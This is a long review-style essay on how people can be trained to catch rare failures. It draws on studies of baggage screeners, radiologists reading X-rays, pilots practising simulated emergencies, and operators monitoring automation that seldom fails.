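If examples work by making targets seem more common, changing people's beliefs about how common targets are might be enough. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues tried this in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012). When people correctly answered that there was no target, the researchers told them 20% of the time that they had missed one.

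The false feedback was based on the idea that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. For example, someone who checks 1,000 cases containing 20 targets, and makes eight misses and eight false alarms, has balanced the two kinds of error but has missed 40% of the targets and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the normal cases. If told of extra misses, that person will think the balance is off and report targets more freely. As predicted, people who received false feedback caught more targets and raised more false alarms. However, they also earned and lost points for their answers, so the feedback may not have been the only cause.

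Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, removed the points and used mammograms. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a cancer. Four times during the task, some of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, regardless of how they had actually done. They then missed fewer cancers than people given no feedback, but they also flagged more healthy images, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Telling people that they were doing better than average made no difference to either kind of error.

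Kunar and colleagues then gave people false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. Misses did not fall, and false alarms rose. So people did not become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, even when they believed they were raising too many false alarms.

False feedback is not tied to any particular target, so it could make people readier to report kinds of failure that nobody has planted. These experiments did not test that, because Kunar and colleagues used four cancers and made sure beforehand that each person could recognise them. An employer using this method would also have to keep lying to staff about their work. With planted test items, the employer could instead give staff true feedback about real misses.

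Honest appeals to motivation have had mixed results. When people signed a pledge to do their best, the low-prevalence effect shrank in searches for letters but not in searches of mammograms. People missed fewer cancers after Kunar and colleagues stressed the medical importance of the task, but the written warning in the road experiments did not measurably help.

### Naming the most suspicious item every time

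In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. This meant people didn't have to decide whether to report anything, and they needed no training. In three experiments with a total of 125 adults, the researchers found strong low-prevalence effects under the usual instructions and none when people picked the most similar item.

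The result shows that people can still find rare targets when they can't answer that nothing is there. It doesn't show that their sensitivity improved, because under the new instruction they no longer need a criterion for deciding whether a target is present. A screener who followed it would point to something in every bag, and somebody would then have to decide which of those items were weapons.

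Gillies and Kosovicheva tried adding that decision in a 2025 study, which Becker and colleagues describe. People first picked the item most like the target and then said whether it was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned at the second step, where people who had picked the right item were again too reluctant to call it a target when targets were rare. The first step also required them to know what the target looked like, so it offers little help with a failure that nobody has described to them.

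## Can people learn to spot failures by studying what is normal?

A home-made bomb can take almost any form, so no set of examples can show screeners every one. Permitted items are much easier to learn because they vary less and screeners see them all day. A screener who knew those items well could report anything unfamiliar without knowing what the threat looked like. The fire officer who left the burning house because it felt wrong did much the same.

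Laboratory research gives the idea some support. People searching for something usually hold a mental description of it, called a target template. They can also learn a template for rejection, a description of what to ignore, which can help them find a target nobody has described to them. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, tested whether novices could use such templates on X-rayed baggage.

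### Learning the permitted items

In the first of their four experiments, 60 volunteers trained in three groups of 20. On each of 196 trials, they saw an X-ray of a single object, chose its category from a list of 14 and learned whether they were right. One group saw only permitted items and another saw only threats, such as guns, knives and explosives. The third group spent half of the trials on each.

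The volunteers then judged 168 bags as safe or dangerous. Each bag held six objects and stayed on screen for five seconds. Half the bags contained a threat. None of these threats had appeared in training, although some of the permitted items had.

| What people trained on | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Permitted items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
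| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who had studied only permitted items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than people who had practised on the kinds of threat used in the test. The permitted-items group caught fewer threats because it also had a stricter criterion for calling a bag dangerous. Under the equal-width model, the group trained on threats would have caught only about 49% of them if its false-alarm rate had been 15%.

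Muhl-Richardson and colleagues see the stricter criterion as a practical strength, since real threats are extremely rare and false alarms slow the queue. But the group that used it missed 38% of the threats, which few airports would accept. Training on both kinds of item looks better. It halved the false alarms compared with training on threats alone, and the small drop in hits could be due to chance. The researchers expect airports to adopt something like it, because no real screener would go without seeing threats.

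The gain did not come from memorising particular pictures. People who had studied permitted items had a d′ 0.53 higher than those who had studied threats when bags contained at most one item from the training, and 0.38 higher when bags contained two or more.

However, the instructions may explain part of the gain. The researchers told the group trained on permitted items to treat anything they didn't recognise as dangerous, and told the group trained on threats to treat unrecognised items as safe. The experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of what people had learned.

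People also still missed rarer kinds of threat more often after the training. Seven kinds, including grenades and throwing stars, each appeared in about 2% of the test bags, while the other seven each appeared in 3% to 7%. Across the three groups, the odds of catching a threat were about 44% lower for the rarer kinds. The same seven kinds were always the rare ones, so some of them may have been missed because they were harder to recognise. In all four experiments, half of the bags contained a threat, so the research does not show how the training would work where threats of any kind are rare.

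It is also only a partial test of unpredictable threats. The people who had studied permitted items had no training on the threats, but most adults know roughly what a gun or a knife looks like. The researchers did not report separate results for the most varied threats, such as explosives, for which the method should be most useful.

### Fuller bags and longer training

In the second experiment, 50 people sorted permitted items into the same categories and then into three broader groups. The broader groups were meaningful (wearables, multimedia and household objects) for half of the people and alphabetical for the other half. The meaningful groups gave no reliable advantage. Both halves had about the same sensitivity as the people in the first experiment who had studied only permitted items, which suggests that the earlier score was not due to chance.

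The third experiment, with another 50 people, included bags in which the objects overlapped more, as they do in real luggage. Overlap hides the edges of objects and changes their colours in the X-ray. People trained on permitted items caught 67% of the threats in ordinary bags but about 41% in the more crowded ones. The false alarm rate was about 22% for both. Paying people for accuracy made no measurable difference.

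For the last experiment, the researchers designed a longer course and compared it with ordinary practice. Sixteen people took the course, in which they sorted permitted items, first singly and then in threes, and practised on some full bags. Another 16 practised only on full bags for the same total time. Both groups trained over two days and received feedback. In ordinary bags, the people on the course caught 81% of the threats and the others caught 74%, with almost the same false alarm rate. In crowded bags, the detection rates were 44% and 41%.

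The overall rise in hits was statistically reliable, but the difference in d′ (1.62 compared with 1.37) could be due to chance and was only about half as large as in the first experiment. This comparison of the two groups is arguably more useful to an employer, because both practised on realistic bags for part or all of their training.

### More healthy X-rays in the practice set

Medical students learn mostly from images of disease. Teaching collections of X-rays usually contain mostly abnormal cases, according to Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*. A radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that academic training usually leaves out reading normal cases.

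In 2012, Martin Pusic and colleagues varied the share of abnormal X-rays in the practice sets they gave to emergency doctors in training. Doctors who practised on mostly abnormal images later caught more abnormalities, while those who practised on mostly normal images raised fewer false alarms. Van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, repeated the experiment with 103 medical students who had no formal training in reading chest X-rays. The students practised with feedback on 20 images, of which either 30% or 70% were normal. They also watched a video lecture before or after the practice, then took a test of 20 new images, 12 of them normal.

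The table combines the students who saw the lecture first with those who practised first.

| Normal images in the practice set | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Diseases named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 44% | 53% |
| 70% | 89% | 30% | 51% |

By the equal-width formula, these averages give a d′ of about 2.0 for the students who practised on few normal images and 1.8 for those who practised on many. The difference is too small to mean much when hit rates are so close to 100%. Van Geel and colleagues also conclude that the criterion had shifted. Twenty practice images were enough to shift it, even though nobody told the students what share of the images was normal.

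The practice sets were all the same length, so every extra normal image replaced an abnormal one. Students with 14 normal images had only six abnormal ones, yet they named about as many diseases correctly as students who had more abnormal images. The normal images may have taught them something useful, but no more than the abnormal images they replaced. Watching the lecture before practising improved sensitivity more, because it reduced false alarms without reducing hits.

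Van Geel and colleagues recommend practice sets with a realistic share of disease. They argue that this is unlikely to make novices miss more abnormalities, because novices tend to report too many. But in their test, the share of missed abnormalities rose from 3% to 11% when most of the practice images were normal. In breast screening, a realistic set would contain hardly any cancers. Experiments on rare targets suggest that people who practised on such a set would become very reluctant to report one.

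The mix of cases in a test also affects how good trainees appear to be. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Snaith, 2016) compared a test of mostly abnormal images with one that reflected a hospital's usual workload. Radiographers caught 87.1% of the abnormalities in the first and 78.5% in the second. A course that ends with a test full of failures can therefore make trainees look better at catching them than they will be at work.

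Over a longer period, learning to recognise normal images seems to be a large part of becoming competent. *Image interpretation performance* followed radiography students from application to graduation. Their accuracy rose by 27% on normal images and 5% on abnormal ones. Because both improved, the students had become better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to report abnormalities. The study does not show which parts of the degree were responsible.

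### Looking at sick and healthy lungs together

A normal image might teach more if students can compare it directly with a diseased one. Ellen Kok and colleagues tested this with 61 medical students in *Learning radiological appearances of diseases* (2013). The students studied chest X-rays of 12 diseases, and about half of the students could compare these with normal images. Those students were better than the others at diagnosing diseases that appear in one place, such as a single lesion, but no better at diagnosing diseases that affect both lungs. Comparison may help most when the abnormal patch stands out against the same spot in a healthy lung. The study measured how well students named diseases, so it does not show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed.

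A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Case Comparisons*, Kok, de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned 84 students to study diseased chest X-rays beside normal images, other cases of the same disease, cases of a different disease, or identical copies. Students who had studied the normal images diagnosed 49% of the diseases and recognised 46% of the normal cases. Those who had seen only identical copies diagnosed 59% of the diseases and recognised 33% of the normal cases.

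This looks more like a greater willingness to answer "normal" than a gain in sensitivity. The scores aren't enough to tell which it was, because naming the wrong disease also counted as an error and there were only six normal cases. The students who compared diseased and normal images also spent less time studying (9 minutes versus 11.5).

Eye-tracking suggests why the normal images helped so little. When the disease was confined to one place, only about 10% of the students' glances between the two pictures involved the abnormality. Half of the glances went from an organ in one picture to a different organ in the other. One student ignored the normal image. Putting a normal case beside a failure may not be enough if the learner doesn't know which parts to compare.

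The newsletter Veterinary View Box describes a study in which veterinary students became better at identifying some chest diseases in animals when they had normal images for comparison. The sample was small, however, and the students worked in uncontrolled conditions.

### Training only on clear-cut cases

Another approach is to make the line between normal and abnormal as clear as possible. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that earlier volunteers had found fairly unambiguous, and another trained on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test with a range of images, but had difficulty with images very unlike those it had trained on.

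Hornsby and Love attribute the gain to how people use memory. They think a person judging a new case recalls a few similar cases, partly at random, so a misleading one sometimes comes to mind. If a type of mammogram is normal 70% of the time, someone who recalls one such case at random and copies its answer will say "normal" 70% of the time and be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the training had left out the misleading tumours, the same person would always recall a normal case and be right in 70% of cases.

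In this example, someone trained only on clear-cut cases is more accurate overall but would miss every tumour that looks normal. Someone with the full range of memories would catch 30% of them. Such training leaves out atypical failures. Hornsby and Love measured overall accuracy, which does not show whether the gain came from better sensitivity or a better-placed criterion, or how many unusual tumours people missed.

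A newer study, *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, examines radiologists' first impression that an image is abnormal, which they form before they find a tumour. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans gave 15 novices nine training sessions with normal mammograms, obvious and subtle cancers, and images with no visible tumour from women who had cancer in the other breast or developed it later. Because everyone trained on both normal and abnormal images, the study can't show how much the normal ones contribute.

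### When does "unfamiliar" mean "dangerous"?

The targetless method had an advantage in the laboratory that it would not have at an airport. The harmless items in the test bags seem to have come from the 14 categories that people had studied, so an item from outside those categories was usually a threat. Real passengers also carry medical devices, hobby tools and home-made presents, and a screener who treated all of these as threats would stop many innocent people.

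Suppose a watcher knows the normal cases perfectly and reports everything that looks odd. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are failures, and all of them look odd, but so do 2% of the normal cases. The watcher reports 100 failures and 1,998 normal cases, so fewer than 5% of the reports are failures. If only one normal case in 10,000 looked odd, the watcher would report about ten normal cases, and 91% of the reports would be failures.

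More study of common cases would not solve the problem, because the harmless oddities really are unusual. The watcher also needs to know something about failures to tell the two apart. If a closer look let the watcher keep 80% of the failures and dismiss 95% of the harmless oddities, the reports would contain 80 failures and about 100 false alarms, so about 44% would be real. This is one reason to expect training on both normal cases and failures to work better than training on either alone. But the watcher would also dismiss 20 failures, probably including those least like any failure they know.

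It helps to define "normal" as narrowly as possible. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues point out that a lung has a predictable layout, whereas a suitcase can hold almost anything in any position. Radiologists often narrow it further by comparing a patient's new images with old ones. A shadow that would be unremarkable in the general population may be suspicious in someone who did not have it last year. *Case Comparisons* cites research in which junior radiologists found abnormalities more easily when they had an earlier normal image beside the new one.

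Knowing the normal cases doesn't help when a failure looks like one of them. The crowded bags are a mild example, since the threats were visible but hard to separate from the objects around them. An attacker may also disguise a weapon as a permitted item. Bainbridge warned that in an automated plant, a controller that compensates for a fault can keep every reading in its usual range. People monitoring for such failures need other evidence, such as a physical search or a measure of how much the controller is compensating.

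An operator's idea of what is normal also goes out of date when the system changes, but updating it constantly can hide a slow fault. If a pump runs slightly hotter each week, an operator who compares it only with the week before may never notice anything wrong. Comparing it with a record from when the pump was known to be healthy would reveal the change, though the operator would still have to work out whether a fault or a hot summer had caused it.

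## Does varied and unpredictable practice prepare people for failures they have not seen?

Knowing how a system normally behaves may help a pilot notice a fault, but the pilot then has to identify the fault and deal with it. Airlines teach this in simulators, though a real fault may look quite unlike the exercise. The practice then helps only if it transfers, meaning that pilots can apply what they learned to a different situation.

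In an experiment published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched the ones they had practised. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. The same pilots faced both versions, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain the gap. The release gives no figures for the size of the gap. Geven blamed a lack of practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

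Reports of real incidents show a similar pattern. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes a review of 107 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents from American crews. Crews handled 19 of the 22 "textbook" emergencies well, but only six of the other 85 events. One pilot who had shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years of flying wrote that it "felt like I had done it a thousand times before". Simulator training can prepare people for a very rare event if the event looks like the exercise.

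These figures probably exaggerate the effect of practice. Pilots had practised textbook emergencies a lot, but those emergencies also usually involved a single fault and had a good checklist, which would make them easier even without practice. An event also counted as badly handled if the problem lay with the checklist or with someone outside the cockpit. And crews may be more likely to report an unusual event if it went badly.

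Burian and colleagues also describe how simulator sessions differ from real emergencies. To save time, instructors present one malfunction after another and often reset the simulator before the crew has finished dealing with the first. There is almost always a checklist for the malfunction, and it almost always works. The crew seldom has to cope with bad weather or other traffic at the same time.

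### Announced and unannounced faults

In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested whether less predictable practice would transfer better. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, which took about 30 minutes in total. An engine failed during take-off in six runs and on the way to the runway in four. The rudder failed in the other four.

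Ten of the pilots practised repetitively. They flew all the take-offs first, then all the rudder failures, then the remaining engine failures, and most runs exactly repeated an earlier one. The instructor told them in advance what would fail and how to respond.

For the other ten, the kind of failure changed after every two runs. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Before the second run, they learned what the failure had been and how to respond to it. The researchers also varied which engine failed, when it failed and where the wind came from, and they added turbulence or poor visibility to some runs.

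The main test came later in the same session, at a different simulated airport. As the aircraft took off, its right engine gradually lost 60% of its thrust. Later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. The pilots had to fly a circuit and land.

An aircraft with one weak engine swings and rolls towards the weak side. The pilot can hold it straight with the rudder and the ailerons (hinged panels on the wings), but these have less effect as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer counter full power from the good engine. A pilot who sees the speed falling will naturally add power, but here that can roll the aircraft over. The safer choices are to land fast, or to use little power and descend more steeply. The pilots had all practised countering the individual faults, but not working out how to land like this.

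| Result in the main test | Varied practice | Repeated practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine fault | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder fault | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
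| Ease of understanding the faults, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

If the kind of practice had made no difference, a split as uneven as nine successful landings against two would occur by chance in about one experiment in 180. The size of the benefit is far less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 86 percentage points for the gap in successful landings.

The pilots who had practised varied faults did not name the engine fault any faster. They named the rudder fault faster on average, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it at all, and the difference could be due to chance. The varied-practice group clearly responded better to the faults. They used less power as they slowed down, whereas three of the other pilots made things worse by adding power after they had lost control of the roll. The experiment is therefore good evidence that varied practice can improve the response to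 an unusual failure, but weak evidence that it speeds up recognition.

Before the main test, each pilot met a fault unrelated to uneven power. From lift-off, the speed display fell one knot further below the true speed every second. Pilots could work this out by comparing the display with the angle of the nose, the ground speed or the feel of the controls. They took an average of 118 seconds after varied practice and 136 seconds after repeated practice, a difference that could again be due to chance. Varied practice had not made pilots measurably better at handling surprises in general, but with only nine usable times in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

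### Why slower practice can teach more

During practice, the pilots who faced varied faults were slower to name the rudder failures, and also the engine failures near the runway the first time these came up. An instructor who judged the two methods by the practice runs alone might have preferred the repetitive one.

The pilots who practised repetitively were faster because they only had to confirm a fault that the instructor had just described. The others had to check the instruments, think of an explanation and see whether it fitted, as pilots must when their understanding of a situation proves wrong in a real emergency. This takes time, but it gives them practice at diagnosing faults, which they don't get when the fault is announced.

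Changing the details may also help people learn which features of a situation matter. Suppose that a pilot's first exercise has five noticeable features, such as the failed engine, the wind and the height, and only one of them determines the right response. If the exercise repeats exactly, the four misleading features fit the right response every time, and the pilot could learn to rely on any of them. Now suppose that each misleading feature has two possible values and takes one at random on every new run. The average number that have fitted every run so far is then

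misleading features left = 4 ÷ 2ⁿ

where n is the number of new runs. One new run leaves two on average, and three leave half of one. Real pilots also know how aircraft work, so they would rule out some features without needing any practice.

Mixing the kinds of failure also gives pilots practice at working out what is wrong, because they have to choose among several explanations each time. A pilot who has just dealt with three rudder failures, and knows that the next run is another, doesn't have to make that choice. Some mathematics teachers similarly mix types of problem so that pupils can't assume the last method will work again.

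The experiment can't show which of these mechanisms mattered, because the same ten pilots got the unannounced faults, the changing details and the mixed order. The practice schedule also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. In the repetitive version, the right engine failed only in take-offs that the pilots were supposed to abandon on the runway. Pilots who did so never flew with a failed right engine until the main test, when the right engine lost power. The pilots with varied practice had already made four such flights. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from remembering a similar case, as the exemplar account of recognition would predict, rather than from a deeper understanding of uneven power.

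That makes the test less unfamiliar than it first appears, though the advantage still has some use, since covering more cases is one purpose of varying practice. Three of the pilots with varied practice also lost control of the roll during training, which may have taught them the danger directly. The difference in landings remained statistically reliable when the researchers left these three out.

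Every practice run also contained a failure, and both groups knew it. Pilots in the varied group did not know what would fail, but they never had to notice a failure after a long series of normal flights. The experiment therefore did not test whether varied practice reduces the low-prevalence effect.

### Watching a failure develop

Practice can also vary in how much of a failure people see before they respond. Instructors disagree about whether pilots should fly a simulated aircraft into a stall themselves. Doing so lets them experience the warning signs in order, but they have to ignore alarms they should normally act on at once. Some instructors fear that pilots will learn to ignore the same alarms in real flight.

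Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half flew into each stall themselves and recovered only at a set point. The other half started each exercise from a paused simulation, with the stall or its warnings already present, and recovered as soon as the simulation began to run. Each pilot did 12 exercises. Later in the session, a sudden gust of wind brought the aircraft into an unexpected stall.

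The results did not support the fear about alarms. Pilots who had flown past the warnings in practice began to push the nose down 2.4 seconds after the gust, and the others after 2.5 seconds. However, those who had flown into the stalls felt more time pressure in the surprise test, rating it 66 out of 100, compared with 53 for the others. They had controlled the pace in their exercises, which may have made the sudden stall feel more rushed.

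The pilots then judged whether each of six simulated situations was a stall, and two of them were. Those who had seen stalls develop tended to do better, but the overall difference could be due to chance. It came mainly from one situation in which the aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast. Four of the 20 pilots who had started from a pause mistook this for a stall, compared with none of the 20 who had seen stalls develop. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives about a one-in-nine probability of a split at least this uneven by chance, and this was the most uneven result of the six. If the effect is real, seeing how a stall develops helped pilots avoid false alarms.

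*Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the same experiment, describes how pilots handled a stall that arose during another emergency, when an unexpected alarm warned of high ground ahead. Two pilots in each group slowed down so much while climbing away that they set off the stall warning, and one in each group hit the ground in the simulation. The two who crashed had practised a dozen stall recoveries less than an hour earlier. They had done most of their flying in aircraft with automatic stall protection, which may have contributed, but two cases are too few to tell.

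Landman and colleagues recommend both kinds of exercise, so that pilots see how a stall develops and also practise taking over suddenly. No group in their experiment practised both, so the benefit of combining them is still a reasonable guess.

Unrealistic training can have harmful effects that don't appear in performance scores. In a companion study, TNO's *Negative Transfer of Training* (2023), instructors overruled some pilots' decisions during practice. This had no significant effect on their performance in later tests of the same kind of event, but 32% of the pilots who took part said that they had been confused during the tests and that the training had influenced their decisions.

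### What the rules ask for

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* notes that new aviation regulations recommend including surprise and startle in training for upsets, in which an aircraft departs from normal flight. Surprise and startle are different responses. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used sudden, loud or threatening events to startle pilots, and rare, unfamiliar or puzzling ones to surprise them.

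European rules for commercial flights require training programmes to address both reactions, according to *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation regulator. The requirement covers upset training, teamwork training and evidence-based training, in which airlines train and assess general competencies, such as problem solving, instead of only rehearsing a fixed list of manoeuvres. Evidence-based training is fast becoming an industry standard, according to *Expect the unexpected* from the trade blog OPSGROUP.

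NLR also says that little was known about how to train pilots to manage startle and surprise. So the rules came before most of the evidence. The rules also compete with older requirements. In 2018, pilots' regular checks still had to use standardised scenarios, which are fairer to the pilots but easier to predict. Burian and colleagues explain that most airlines treat the number of training days as fixed, so they tend to drop whatever the rules do not require.

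Some trainers teach a general routine for the first moments of any surprise. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a test that Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, ran with 40 two-pilot crews. About half received a briefing and one hour of simulator practice, in which they learned to set the nose angle and engine power and level the wings before analysing the problem and deciding what to do. In a scenario resembling Air France 447, trained crews averaged 3.72 and untrained crews 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 met the official standard for airline pilots. The gap was about as large in a second scenario, in which a landing-gear warning interrupted an approach with limited fuel.

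The similar gains in two different emergencies suggest that the routine may transfer more widely than practice with one type of fault. But the scores were ratings, and if the raters knew which crews had learned the routine, the scores could partly reflect how well those crews followed it. The routine also gives crews time to identify a fault but does not teach them what the fault might be. Gillen found that identifying the problem was the most important factor in the first scenario.

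NLR tested a related technique with 40 volunteer pilots from the Dutch airline KLM. Pilots could apply it after a short course, and they became better at gathering information after an unexpected event. A classroom session plus simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone. The researchers concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the technique to remain effective.

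### Teaching the whole category

Another approach is to teach people how varied one kind of failure can be. In a theoretical paper, Clewley and Nixon discuss using the psychology of categories to improve pilot training or to reorganise the reference material that crews use in flight. For example, an instructor might show a pilot an obvious fuel leak beside one whose only early sign is a slow fall in the predicted landing fuel. The pilot would compare both with an ordinary, harmless imbalance between the tanks to learn how to tell the difference.

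This would be quite different from current practice. According to Clewley, pilots now meet a failure briefly in the simulator, often combined with several other unusual events. A pilot who meets one leak that way has little chance to learn what leaks have in common.

The idea is plausible but seems untested. Clewley and Nixon's experiments, including *A new facet of category theory* (2022), measured how pilots handled typical and atypical events but did not train them to do better. The closest evidence comes from medical students who studied diseased lungs beside healthy ones, with mixed results. Like those students, pilots would probably need someone to point out which signs to compare.

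A fair test would give two groups of pilots the same amount of practice with fuel leaks. One group would practise only with typical leaks, and the other with both typical and atypical ones. Both groups would then face an atypical leak that neither had seen, along with some harmless fuel problems. The harmless problems are essential because pilots who have learned that a leak can take many forms may start to mistake such problems for leaks.

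### How long does it last?

The Dutch experiments on varied faults and on stalls both tested pilots in the same session as their training. Airline pilots may not need a skill until months or years after practising it, as happened to the crew of Air France 447 with stall recovery. Gillen called for research over longer intervals.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how well pilots keep the ability to fly by hand when automation does most of the flying. Instrument scanning and aircraft control held up reasonably well. Mental skills were more fragile, and Casner and colleagues suggest that keeping them may depend on how actively pilots engage while supervising the automation. If the same is true of diagnosing faults, pilots might remember how to recover from a stall long after they have become slow to recognise one.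 However, the study covered routine flying skills, not rare failures.

Some recent support for varied practice comes from surgery. Vamadevan, Konge and Bjerrum (2024), in *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training*, randomly assigned 36 people to practise simulated keyhole surgery in a varied way or to direct their own practice. The varied practice worked better. The result is some evidence for the general principle, but it does not replicate the experiment with the 20 pilots, because keyhole surgery depends heavily on hand skills and self-directed practice is not the same as repeating one exercise.

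The evidence for training pilots to recognise spatial disorientation, in which they misjudge how their aircraft is moving or which way is up, still consists largely of pilots' opinions. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said that training helped them recognise disorientation in flight. Surveys of several air forces are also favourable. But pilots can't report the occasions when they were disoriented and never knew it, and *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft*, a review, found only one simulator programme, in the Polish air force, whose effects researchers had measured.

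Varied practice is best supported as preparation for new combinations of faults that people have already seen, as in the test with a weak engine and a weak rudder. No comparable evidence exists for failures that share nothing with the training. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue for general problem-solving skills, as Bainbridge did, because modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They also judged the research unsuitable for a formal meta-analysis, which would combine the results of separate studies into one estimate.

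Some failures depend on parts of a system that nobody in the training department knows about. In the 1991 Gottröra accident in Sweden, an MD-81 airliner took ice into its engines during takeoff. The damaged engines began to surge, and an automatic system increased their power without the pilots' knowledge. This made the surging worse and helped destroy both engines. Burian and colleagues report that neither the pilots nor the airline had known the aircraft had this system.

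## Why is a machine that seldom fails hard to monitor, and does practising its failures help?

The pilots at Gottröra could not have monitored their automatic system because they didn't know they had it. People who supervise automation usually know what to watch, but find it hard to monitor because it nearly always works. If an aid is right 999 times in 1,000, its errors have a prevalence of 0.1%, and the person checking it will probably miss many of them for that reason alone. Monitoring gets harder still because each success gives the person more reason to trust the machine, and other work competes for the time that checking takes. The person also stops running the process by hand, which is how operators used to learn what normal looks like.

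### How trust grows

Suppose that someone starts with no idea how reliable a machine is. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, they should estimate

chance that the next case goes wrong = (failures so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

After 20 correct cases, the estimated chance of failure is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Another correct case lowers it only to 4.3%. If the 21st case is a failure, the estimate rises to 8.7%, and it takes another 21 correct cases to bring it back to 4.5%. So even a person who weighs the evidence perfectly should gain trust slowly and lose it quickly.

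Twenty successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a machine that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure.

When failures are very rare, most people never experience one, so their trust never falls sharply. National Academies slides on trust in automation describe a "black swan" failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across the whole population but never happens to the typical user. That user's own experience can only increase their trust, however dangerous the failure is.

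### When other work needs attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation when they also have other things to do. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Each person did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some of them, and the person was supposed to catch those.

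For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed constant were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine switched. But when monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whether or not the reliability changed.

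The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them because they had other work and had stopped looking often enough. High reliability can't be the whole reason they looked less, because some of the people whose automated routine performed consistently had one that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Consistent performance may be enough to make people look less often.

Even with the better routine, people missed one malfunction in eight, far more than anyone would accept in a real cockpit. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman published a test closer to real conditions, in which the automation failed only once. People who had several tasks to do often missed that failure, particularly when it came late in the session. Testing each person on a single failure measures performance only roughly, since they either catch it or don't, but it is the right test for a failure that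 may happen once in a career.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

Parasuraman and colleagues called the drop in detection "complacency", which implies that people should have checked more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone checked too little. Even a person who divides their time perfectly among several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs.

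For example, suppose an operator's other duties make it best to check a gauge once every five minutes, and a fault shows on the gauge for two minutes before it does damage. If faults are equally likely to start at any moment, the operator will miss 60% of them. An investigator who looked only at the misses might call this operator complacent, although checking more often would have done more harm elsewhere.

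To decide whether someone is complacent, we need to know how much checking the job warranted. In a simple case, a check is worth making if

error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose each of an aid's mistakes takes a working day, or 480 minutes, to put right, and a one-minute check catches 80% of them. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, each check saves 3.8 minutes on average and is clearly worth making. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a check takes longer than the 0.4 minutes or so that it saves. The break-even point is one error in 384 cases. If an error could wreck a plant or kill a patient, a check would be worth making even if the aid were wrong far less often.

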